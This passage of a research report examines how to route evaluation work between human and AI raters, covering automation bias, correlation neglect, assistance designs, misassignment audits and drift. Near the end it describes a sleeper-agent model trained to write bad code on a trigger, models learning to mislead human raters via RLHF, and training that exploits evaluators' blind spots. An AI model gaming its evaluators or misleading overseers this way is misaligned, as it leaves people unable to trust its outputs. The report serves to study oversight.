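| Predicting which answer people prefer (Arena100K) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1 of 7 |
| Checking difficult mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 of 5 |

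Selection worked best on LLMBar, where different raters were useful for different kinds of comparison. On MATH-500, using every rater was more accurate. The "all raters" column understates what a full panel can do, because a better way of combining all seven raters had slightly lower squared error than the selected panel on both LLMBar and JailbreakBench. The main benefit of selection was that it needed at most half as many calls.

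The researchers also added four exact copies of one rater to the LLMBar panel. Their method ignored the copies, but a method that weighted each rater by its general reliability counted the same opinion five times, and its squared error rose from 0.21 to 0.29.

The roles were less stable than the results. Halving the number of gold labels hardly changed the squared error on LLMBar, but of all the rater assignments in the two plans, only about a quarter appeared in both. Even the most frequent specialist assignments appeared in only five or six of ten random data splits. A stricter threshold reduced the panel to two raters per item and raised accuracy to 74.4%, which suggests some apparent specialists had been selected by chance. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping only assignments that recur in at least half of the splits and collecting more labels before relying on the others.

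### Panels of people and models

Zhu and colleagues tested only automated raters, but an organisation could add people as candidates, because the method needs only their verdicts and costs. If one human rating costs as much as 50 AI calls, a person would have to lower the error much more than another AI rater would to be selected. People whose errors differ from the models' might still be selected, especially if they differ on one kind of item.

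A mixed panel would need extra precautions. Someone other than the people being assessed has to provide the gold labels, because people graded against their own labels would look perfect. Each human candidate also has to judge many of the labelled items, although asking a random selection of people about each item, as DeSalvo and colleagues do, could reduce this work. It may also be safer to assign roles to groups with similar training, such as cardiologists, than to individuals.

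Not every member of such a panel would have to give a complete verdict, because the method can learn what any kind of answer implies about the outcome. A cardiologist who can only rule out heart disease could join as a specialist for the records that an AI rater flags as possible cases.

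## What happens when the human sees the model's opinion

A cardiologist who receives a record because an AI rater flagged it as a possible heart case may also see the AI's diagnosis. The diagnosis might remind them of something easy to overlook, or it might lead them to drop a correct answer. Dropping a correct answer does the most harm when the router has sent the record to the right person, because that person probably has knowledge the AI lacks and stops contributing it when they adopt the AI's diagnosis.

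### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In a commission error, a person accepts something the machine got wrong, even when other information contradicts it. Suppose an AI rater marks three doubtful sentences in a report. A reviewer who checks only those three and misses a false sentence the AI left unmarked makes an omission error. A reviewer who deletes a true sentence because the AI marked it makes a commission error.

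People seem to defer to a model largely because it saves effort. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. People defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. This is a problem for AI oversight, because people want help mainly with outputs that are hard to check.

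Seeing a model's opinion can have a very large effect on a human's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even long experience gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions. These figures don't predict accuracy in a clinic, because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong.

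A simple example shows how this can undo a good assignment. Suppose a router sends a person 100 true-or-false items on which the person, working alone, would be right 70 times and the AI 60 times:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 45 | 15 |
| AI wrong | 25 | 15 |

The two disagree on 40 items. If the person sees the AI's verdicts and switches to the AI's answer on 40% of these items, regardless of who is right, they gain six correct answers and lose ten, so their score falls from 70 to 66. If they always switch, it falls to 60, the same as if the router had left the items with the AI.

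Seeing the AI's verdicts helps only if the person can tell good advice from bad. Here, the person must be at least 1.67 times as likely to switch to the AI's verdict when it is right as when it is wrong, because the items that only the person gets right outnumber those that only the AI gets right by 25 to 15. The better the router is at finding items that only humans get right, the more selective the person has to be about switching.

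### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who weighs the AI's opinion carefully can still end up worse off if they treat it as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this habit correlation neglect. Earlier experiments found it in people who combine information from several sources.

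One of their examples concerns a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is only 6.5%. If both do, and they rely on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI reads the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, it flags exactly the same patients, and the chance is still 6.5% when both agree. A doctor who mistook the AI's agreement for independent evidence would put the chance at 83.1%.

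The general model concerns estimates of a quantity, such as the quality of a report. It measures how good an estimate is by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the human's own information and τ_A that of the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's information that the human already has. A person who treats the two sources as independent, but is otherwise perfectly rational, has a mean squared error of

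1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error the person would have if the two sources were independent. The second is the extra error that overlap causes, partly because the AI adds less new information and partly because the person counts the shared evidence twice.

Suppose a human rater has made ten observations about a report and an AI rater has made five, four of which are among the human's ten. Let each observation have a precision of 0.1 and the prior knowledge a precision of 1. The AI has one observation that the human lacks, so its estimate contains some new information. The model gives these errors:

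| Who makes the estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.667 |
| Human who treats the AI's estimate as independent | 0.528 |
| Human alone | 0.500 |
| Human who combines the two estimates ideally | 0.493 |
| Human who sees the AI's five observations | 0.476 |

The human does worse with the AI's estimate than without it, although the estimate is informative. Even a human who used the estimate ideally would benefit only slightly, because they could not tell from a single number which part of it is new. Someone who sees the AI's observations can recognise the four familiar ones and add the fifth. In this model, it is therefore better to show people the AI's evidence than its conclusion.

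Amin and colleagues prove that advice always helps such a person if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

so a weak AI does harm and a stronger one may not. But a strong enough AI does better alone than the person does with its help. If the human's information is as precise as the prior knowledge and two thirds of the AI's information overlaps with it, the assisted human beats both the human and the AI alone only while the AI's precision is between 0.67 and 1.11 times the human's. At an overlap of three quarters or more, no such range exists.

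In this model, a person who combined the two sources ideally would never do worse than the AI alone, so the person is dispensable only if they use the advice poorly. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that separate new information from what people already know. They also argue that overlap stays about the same as models improve, provided the models keep drawing on the same pool of information. If so, a better model that draws on the same pool would not make double counting rarer.

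The theory has hardly been tested against data so far. Nobody has measured the overlap between human and AI raters in these terms, and real people also make other mistakes, such as ignoring good advice. The theory predicts that in AI evaluation, showing people a model's evidence should help more than showing them its verdict, and an experiment can check this.

### Nine kinds of help for fact-checkers

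Jain and colleagues had already run such an experiment on the 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about and left to people. The AI's help could easily have done harm, since the AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences.

The researchers divided their online raters into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without assistance, though its members could search the web as before. Eight groups saw different selections from the AI's output:

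- search results
- evidence, meaning word-for-word quotes from web pages, always together with the search results
- reasoning, which listed the claims in the sentence and explained what the evidence implied about each
- verdicts on the claims or on the whole sentence
- the AI's confidence, as a word and a percentage

The last group saw a debate made up of two complete outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was inaccurate. The interface warned raters in several places that the AI's material could be misleading.

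To see whether raters relied on the AI appropriately, the researchers separated the sentences it had judged correctly from those it had judged wrongly. These are the main results for individual raters:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
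| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | significantly worse |
| Overall verdict only | significantly better | no clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | significantly better | significantly worse |
| Debate | no clear change | no clear change |

Evidence was the only kind of help that raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could be chance. Overall, raters with evidence were right on 73.3% of the 280 sentences, compared with about 67% for raters without assistance.

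Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so it produced no significant gain overall. Raters who saw the overall verdict with a confidence score still followed wrong verdicts too often, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated and, on these sentences, always low.

Debate seems to have stopped over-reliance by making people ignore the AI altogether. Raters who saw both sides did about as well as unassisted raters on both kinds of sentence. Perhaps two opposing arguments of similar quality cancelled out, or perhaps they took too long to read. The debate had only one round, without rebuttals, so we can't infer much from the result about longer debates in which each side attacks the other's mistakes.

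The advantage of evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. Its p-value was 0.023, but if none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, at least one would still reach that level about one time in five, assuming independent tests. In a follow-up with 264 raters, individuals who saw the evidence were right 75.1% of the time, which makes a fluke less likely. The measure of over-reliance is also rough, because the AI can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence, and a rater who trusts the evidence on those sentences is relying on the AI in the right way.

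The follow-up collected enough ratings for a majority vote, which was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences when people saw evidence, compared with 71.3% in the earlier vote without assistance. That added about 37 correct verdicts across all 1,918 sentences and raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. The AI alone had scored 87.7%, so routing the uncertain sentences to people had added 1.6 points, and assisting those people added slightly more.

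Some of this gain may come from practice, because many of the raters had taken part before. In a later round, unassisted raters brought the total to 90.3%, even though each sentence received fewer ratings, and by then evidence no longer helped.

### Two suggested answers

Xu and colleagues tested another kind of help, called top-2 assistance, on the same 122 low-confidence items they used for subtask delegation. Raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Showing two answers could in theory prevent blind acceptance, because the rater has to choose between them.

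Average accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the 37.7% the AI scored alone. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI had answered correctly and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on items it had got wrong. Given the number of items in each group, about two thirds of the total gain came from items the AI already had right. In a routed system, the gains on those items are worth little, because the organisation could have got the same answers from the AI without paying anyone. The routed system's overall accuracy was 69.3% with or without top-2 assistance.

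Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the fact-checking study's stricter standard, because raters did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they would have alone. A right answer on the screen also naturally helps more than two answers that may both be wrong. The result therefore shows that the suggestions rarely helped people correct the AI, but not that they made people worse at correcting it.

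The individual answers give some support to the researchers' interpretation. Raters tended to stick to the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious tasks, they used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of working through the material. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving the rater of a long story a specific idea to look for, or by being close enough to the right answer that the rater could easily fix them.

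### Physicians trained to question AI

The raters in both studies were lay people, who might defer to a machine because they lack expertise. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 qualified physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically.

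Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult them. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

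Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the three altered ones was about 28 points. The share of cases where the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct also fell, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

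The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse results than right advice, but it had no group that worked without advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from right advice improving results rather than wrong advice worsening them. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

The result may also have little to do with machines. The trial did not test whether people would have been misled as much by the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. If they would have, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what happened. Either way, an evaluator who sees a wrong verdict may adopt it, but the best remedy depends on the cause. Teaching people about the weaknesses of AI should help if they trust machines too much, while controlling what they see may be safer if they are open to any plausible error.

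*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, from 2024, that found the opposite problem. Researchers gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. These physicians had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so much of what it could have contributed did not reach the final answers of the physicians who had it.

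The results of the two trials are compatible. In both, physicians had trouble telling when the model was better than they were, which makes them less accurate because they rely on it too little when it is good and too much when it is wrong. Inexperience with chatbots may also have played a part in the earlier trial, since physicians who ask poor questions get less useful answers.

### When assisted people beat both the human and the AI

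Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to estimate how combinations of people and AI perform on average. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

The researchers expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, the human-AI combinations did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no complementarity.

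The average hides large differences between experiments. Several features of the experiments might explain them:

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better one alone (g) |
|---|---|
| The human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the human | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significantly above zero) |

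Displaying the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference, even though designers often add both in the hope that people will rely on the AI more appropriately.

In one set of experiments, the effect of showing people an AI's answers depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. The tasks shared the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI accuracy of 73%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly.

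The finding has led some people to doubt human oversight in general. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argues that AI alone outperforms human–AI hybrids wherever it is consistently better than people. The experiments support this for one common arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's input and then makes the final decision. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined worked this way. Only three experiments divided the parts of a task between people and the AI beforehand. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily be chance.

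Assistance has worked best where people were better than the AI. A router can create this situation by sending people only the items on which they beat the AI, as happened in the fact-checking study. The same kind of assistance might have failed on the sentences that people did not receive, where the AI was well ahead.

An early example from AI oversight is *CriticGPT*, a model OpenAI introduced in 2024 to find errors in code. Jain and colleagues report that it did this better than individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform it alone. The models in most of these studies are now old, and stronger models will outperform people on more tasks. By the logic of the meta-analysis, showing people the AI's answers will then improve the system's results less often, unless people are given only the items they still judge better than the AI.

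### Approving what a coding agent does

Software developers already review many AI decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The request resembles an AI rater's verdict because it implies that the agent considers the action appropriate, and the developer's role is to notice when the action is inappropriate.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. It attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

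A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful developer will approve 97%. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap between 3% and 39% need not reflect a difference in attention. Measuring attention requires inserting commands that a careful reviewer would refuse.

Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

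The people in the test had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and they may have guessed that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to support replacing human approval with an automatic check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

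The decline is a reason for router designers to send people fewer items. Suppose a reviewer refuses 17% of dangerous commands when requests are rare and 5% when they are frequent. If a router kept requests rare but showed the reviewer only half of the dangerous commands, the reviewer would refuse 8.5% of all dangerous commands, compared with 5% if the router showed everything. In both cases most dangerous commands would get through, so sending fewer requests would not be enough to make this kind of review safe.

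### Which remedies have worked

Telling people to be careful seems to achieve little. The fact-checkers read several warnings and still followed wrong verdicts, and the physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training. Explanations are no safeguard either, since they can increase trust in incorrect recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

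Showing raters the AI's evidence but hiding its verdict is the best-supported approach on a task from AI evaluation, where individual raters gained about six percentage points. It takes little extra work, because the AI has already collected the evidence to reach its own verdict. It is harder to apply where there are no outside sources to quote. In a long record of an agent's actions, the evidence would be the suspicious passages, but highlighting them reveals the AI's opinion, and a rater who reads only those passages could miss others. An organisation might reduce this risk by having raters read the whole record before they see the highlights.

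Another remedy is to have people judge the item themselves before they see the AI's opinion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Explanations that came first had a particularly strong effect on physicians. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. These accounts do not give the size of the effect, so they do not show whether judging first works better than hiding the verdict.

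Judging first also doesn't prevent double counting. A rater who has formed an opinion and then finds that the AI agrees may become much more confident, even when both relied on the same web page. To avoid this, the rater needs to know what the AI based its opinion on. Some researchers have also tried asking people to reflect on their own confidence, which Jain and colleagues say can help. But image experiments by Fügener and colleagues showed that people's confidence is a poor guide on hard items, which are the ones a router tends to send them.

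Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more active form of help in a trial with 72 physicians, all of whom had received AI training. The trial again offered recommendations for six cases, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, meant to give them realistic expectations. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, averaged from the judgements of three language models from different families and shown as a number and a coloured traffic light.

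In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true effect could be small or substantial. Because these physicians saw both cues, the trial can't show which of them helped.

The errors in the trial may also have been easier for the traffic light to catch than ordinary ones, because the researchers had inserted them deliberately and other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. In ordinary use, models share many of their errors, and three models that accept the same false claim would give it a green light. A physician who trusted the light would then be more confident in the error than without it. Repeating the trial with errors that a model made by itself would be worthwhile.

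Designers of a system that routes uncertain items to people must also decide whether to tell them that the AI was unsure. Bondi and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using data from wildlife conservation. People judged more accurately when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction, possibly because the message led them to expect a difficult case.

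Raters in the fact-checking study gave the AI's verdict too much weight although a low confidence score next to it showed that the AI was unsure, which suggests why hiding the prediction matters. An organisation could therefore tell raters that the AI was uncertain and show them its sources, but withhold its verdict until they have recorded their own.

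## Detecting that a task went to the wrong evaluator

A router can send an item to the wrong evaluator without anyone noticing, because an organisation normally records only the chosen evaluator's answer. In the example with 100 items, the router left the AI with three items that only the human would have judged correctly. The record for each of them would contain only the AI's verdict. Even someone who later discovered that the verdict was wrong could not call it a misassignment without also knowing what verdict the human would have given, since the human might have made the same mistake.

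### The effect of handing over an item

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) treats the missing verdict as a problem of cause and effect. Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. In the paper, the treatment is deferral, and the outcome is whether the final verdict is right.

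The problem is easiest to solve when the model also answers the items it hands over. This usually costs little with an AI rater, which can judge every item in the background. If M is the human's verdict, h(X) the model's and Y the gold label, as in the deferral loss, the effect of handing over one item is

effect = 1{M = Y} − 1{h(X) = Y}

The effect is +1 if only the human is right, 0 if both are right or both are wrong, and −1 if only the model is right, which means the task was misassigned.

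In the example with 100 items, the human received 20, of which six had an effect of +1 and four an effect of −1. The average effect was therefore 2/20, or ten percentage points. Palomba and colleagues prove that

gain in overall accuracy = share of items handed over × average effect

which here gives 20% × 10 = 2 points. A small overall gain can thus come from a large effect on a few items. The average can also hide misassignments, since two items at +1 and none at −1 would give the same ten points as ten at +1 and eight at −1.

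Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on simulated data and four real datasets, and analysed the most accurate method for each dataset in detail. When that method handed over the 10% of items that seemed best suited to people, people beat the model on those items by 26.5 points for everyday images and 29.5 points for offensive posts. When it handed over every item, their advantage was only 1.9 points for each, so the methods had evidently found many of the items best suited to people.

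Photographs of galaxies gave a different result. Handing more than 30% of them to people lowered accuracy on those images. Handing over 10% or 20% raised the system's accuracy slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A developer who looked only at the system's accuracy might have concluded that deferral worked.

All these figures describe items that people received. The calculation can find the four misassignments among the human's 20 items, but not the three among the AI's 80, because no human judged those items.

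### Comparing items on both sides of the threshold

When the model's answers to the deferred items are unavailable, for instance because its owner will not share them with an outside auditor, Palomba and colleagues use a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Most deferral systems score each item by how much better a human is likely to do than the model, and hand items above a threshold to a human. Two items with almost the same score should be about equally difficult, even if a human judged one and the model the other.

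Suppose people are right on 78% of the items just above the threshold, and the AI is right on 70% of those just below it. People are then eight points more accurate near the threshold, so the system should lower it and send people a few more items. If the AI were more accurate there, the system should send people fewer. If human time is free, the difference in accuracy should be close to zero at the best threshold, where it no longer matters who judges the next item.

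The simulated data followed this pattern. When the model kept only 20% of the items, people were 35.6 points worse than the model at the threshold. When it kept 60%, they were 48.5 points better. The system was most accurate, at about 90%, when the model kept 40%. On the real datasets, most of the differences were not statistically significant, partly because few items lie close to any threshold. One exception was a method that kept 90% of the offensive posts, which was too many, since people were 34.8 points better than the model at the threshold.

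The comparison assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. If people try harder because they know the model has passed an item to them, the difference partly reflects their extra effort. Researchers can look for such problems by repeating the analysis at a false threshold, where the evaluator does not change and accuracy should not jump. The galaxy data failed this test. Many galaxy images had nearly the same score, so a tiny change in score could mean a large change in the kind of image.

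Even a valid comparison applies only to items near the threshold. Suppose an AI rater keeps every verdict above 62% confidence and passes the rest to people. People and the AI might do equally well at 62%, while the AI misjudges, with 99% confidence, a group of deception cases that people would have recognised. An organisation that has used several thresholds can, under further assumptions, estimate how people and the AI compare between the lowest and highest of them. Above the highest, it needs human verdicts on items the AI would normally keep.

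Palomba and colleagues consider it impractical or unethical to defer items to people at random. That objection is strong when the human's verdict replaces the model's and decides a patient's treatment, but much weaker when an organisation collects a second verdict on an AI output and leaves the first in force.

### Random double rating

In random double rating, an organisation picks finished items at random and asks the other evaluator, human or AI, to judge them without seeing the first verdict. If the two verdicts agree, the item was not misassigned, so only the disagreements need a gold label. In the example with 100 items, the human and the AI disagree on 34, so specialists would have to settle about a third of the audited items.

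The number of audits determines how much a clean result means. If a share p of all items is misassigned, the chance that n random audits find no misassignment is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of tasks are misassigned, the chance that 300 random audits find no misassignment is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An organisation that finds none in 300 audits can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when audits find no misassignment, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of audits.

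Few routers in this field would pass an audit. The best rules that Xu and colleagues tested misassigned 81 of 952 items, or 8.5%, so an audit of 300 items would find about 26 errors.

A clean audit provides very little evidence about rare topics. If a topic makes up 1% of the items, 300 random audits will include about three from it. Three clean results are compatible with a misassignment rate of up to 63% on that topic. Even if the router misassigned half of the topic's items and no others, the whole audit would have a 22% chance of finding nothing. An organisation would need about 300 audits from this topic to get the same 1% limit for it alone, which would take 30,000 audits if it picked items at random. It needs far fewer audits if it samples rare but dangerous topics separately and gives those audits less weight when calculating the overall rate.

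Double rating uses human time mainly on items the AI kept, which routing was supposed to save people from rating. It also has to reproduce the normal human procedure. If the router relies on a majority vote of three people, one auditor's verdict is a poor substitute for the panel's.

### Planted items, disagreement and topics

An organisation can also plant items whose answers it already knows, such as a sound report with a false figure inserted. These items expose inattention well, as the dangerous commands did in Anthropic's test of permission requests.

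It is best to insert items with a known fault before the router rather than directly into the human queue, because the result then shows where the router sent the item and whether that evaluator caught the fault. To show that the item was misassigned, the other evaluator has to judge it too.

Planted items can't reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, and raters may learn to recognise the items. If the items come from public test sets, an AI rater may also have seen them during training, which would make it look better on them than on new work. Xu and colleagues warn that GPT-5-mini may have seen some of their questions this way. With few items, the check can detect a large drop in performance but not a slight one. If a rater gets 80% of 50 planted items right, for example, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

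Disagreement between evaluators is an easier signal to collect because it needs no gold labels. An organisation can run a second AI rater on every item and look more closely at the items where the two raters differ. But disagreement doesn't establish which rater is wrong. In the study by Xu and colleagues, when exactly one side was right, it was the human side only about a quarter of the time, so letting people overrule the AI at every disagreement would have lowered accuracy. Tracking the disagreement rate over time is still useful. If it rises from 20% to 30% after a software update, something has changed, even if the cause isn't yet known.

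Error rates by topic can reveal a problem that the average hides. On chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral improved accuracy by up to 26.2 points for male patients, while the effect for female patients was smaller and not significantly different from zero. They conclude that deferral benefited men but not women. This result is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the effects differ. The test contained only about 880 X-rays, and an effect can miss significance in one group because that group has too few cases.

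Checking many topics also produces false alarms. With 20 independent topics and a 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look abnormal when none is. An organisation should therefore collect new audits from a flagged topic before changing the router. A breakdown by topic also can't reveal a problem in a group that nobody has defined, such as outputs that share an unusual style of argument.

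### Confident errors and shared errors

Errors are especially hard to find when the AI is wrong with high confidence or when both evaluators make the same mistake.

A router based on confidence never sends an AI rater's high-confidence errors to a person. If the rater judges 10,000 items with more than 95% confidence and is wrong on 2% of them, it makes 200 errors that no human normally sees. Random double rating can find some of them, but lowering the threshold slightly will not. The danger is greatest for deception, where Xu and colleagues found the AI's confidence uninformative.

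Xu and colleagues suggest looking for confident errors with probes, though they did not test any. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A probe could help if the activations contain signs of doubt that the model's stated confidence does not reflect. The classifiers that Shi and colleagues trained on Qwen 3.5 9B were probes, and they helped only on some datasets.

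In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) adapted a probe that had recognised flawed programs from a "sleeper agent" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. Other researchers had deliberately trained the sleeper agent to write bad code whenever a certain trigger appeared. On wrong programs from a model without such training, the probe did little better than chance. This may be because the sleeper agent's activations reflected its hidden task, whereas an ordinary mistake may leave no trace inside the model. If so, even a good probe for deliberate sabotage would miss many unintentional errors.

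When both evaluators make the same error, the verdict is wrong even though the task was not misassigned. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI was often unsure about such items, which at least marks them for closer study. If both evaluators are confident and give the same wrong answer, double rating and disagreement checks will pass the item. An organisation can find such cases only by planting items or by having specialists examine some agreements too.

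### When the raters change

A router that works well at first can start sending tasks to the wrong evaluator because of *drift*, a gradual change in the items, the model or the people. Jain and colleagues measured a change in the people in the third round of their fact-checking study, when they recruited from the same pool of online raters. By then, many of the raters had practised on this task and on similar ones for other teams. The four experiments averaged 471 participants each.

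Unassisted individual raters were now right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first round. The AI's help had a different effect on these more skilled raters. On the 280 sentences that the AI was unsure about, individual accuracy was:

| What raters saw | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | no clear difference from no assistance |
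| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | no clear difference from no assistance | 70.0% |

Showing raters evidence no longer helped, probably because practised raters could find it themselves. Showing them the full output, with verdicts and confidence, now made the results worse. With a majority vote on the unsure sentences, the whole system scored 90.3% when raters had no help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output. An organisation that had tested its interface only once, in the second round, would have kept giving raters help that no longer improved the result.

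Practice is the most likely cause of the improvement, but the study did not follow the same raters over time, so weaker raters may have stopped taking part. Money seems a less likely cause. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered unassisted raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Accuracy on the unsure sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

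The improvement did not make the old routing rule badly wrong. The best threshold stayed at or below 75% confidence for every kind of assistance, and the practised raters' majority vote was 85.8% accurate on all sentences, still below the AI's 87.7%. A larger improvement, or one limited to certain subjects, could have left the AI with many items that people had become better at judging.

To notice such changes, an organisation can mix some items with gold labels into each month's work and replace them regularly so that nobody learns the answers. It also needs enough ratings of these items. With 100 ratings in each of two months, a rise from 75.1% to 82.7% would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the standard error of the difference is nearly six points. With 400 ratings a month, the standard error falls to just under three points, and the same rise would usually be noticeable.

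### When a model trains against its evaluator

Evaluation can change the items being evaluated. When developers train a model on an evaluator's verdicts, they reward whatever that evaluator approves, including faults it does not notice. This can turn a good assignment into a bad one even if the evaluator stays the same.

Suppose people find every obvious fault in a model's outputs and no subtle ones, while an AI rater finds half of each kind. Both approve all sound outputs. The developers assign the work to people and train the model on their verdicts, which removes most of the obvious faults:

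| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | Found by people | Found by the AI rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 10 | 20 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| After training | 2 | 10 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

After training, the model makes 12 faulty outputs instead of 30, but people have gone from being the better evaluators to being the worse ones. Training removed the faults they could see and left the others, so the model did not have to learn any new way to mislead them. If it also learned to make faults look convincing, people's results would fall further.

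Wen and colleagues reported this further effect in 2024. They trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using automatic rewards meant to imitate human raters. For questions about long texts, they derived the rewards from human judgements. For programs, they rewarded passing each task's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

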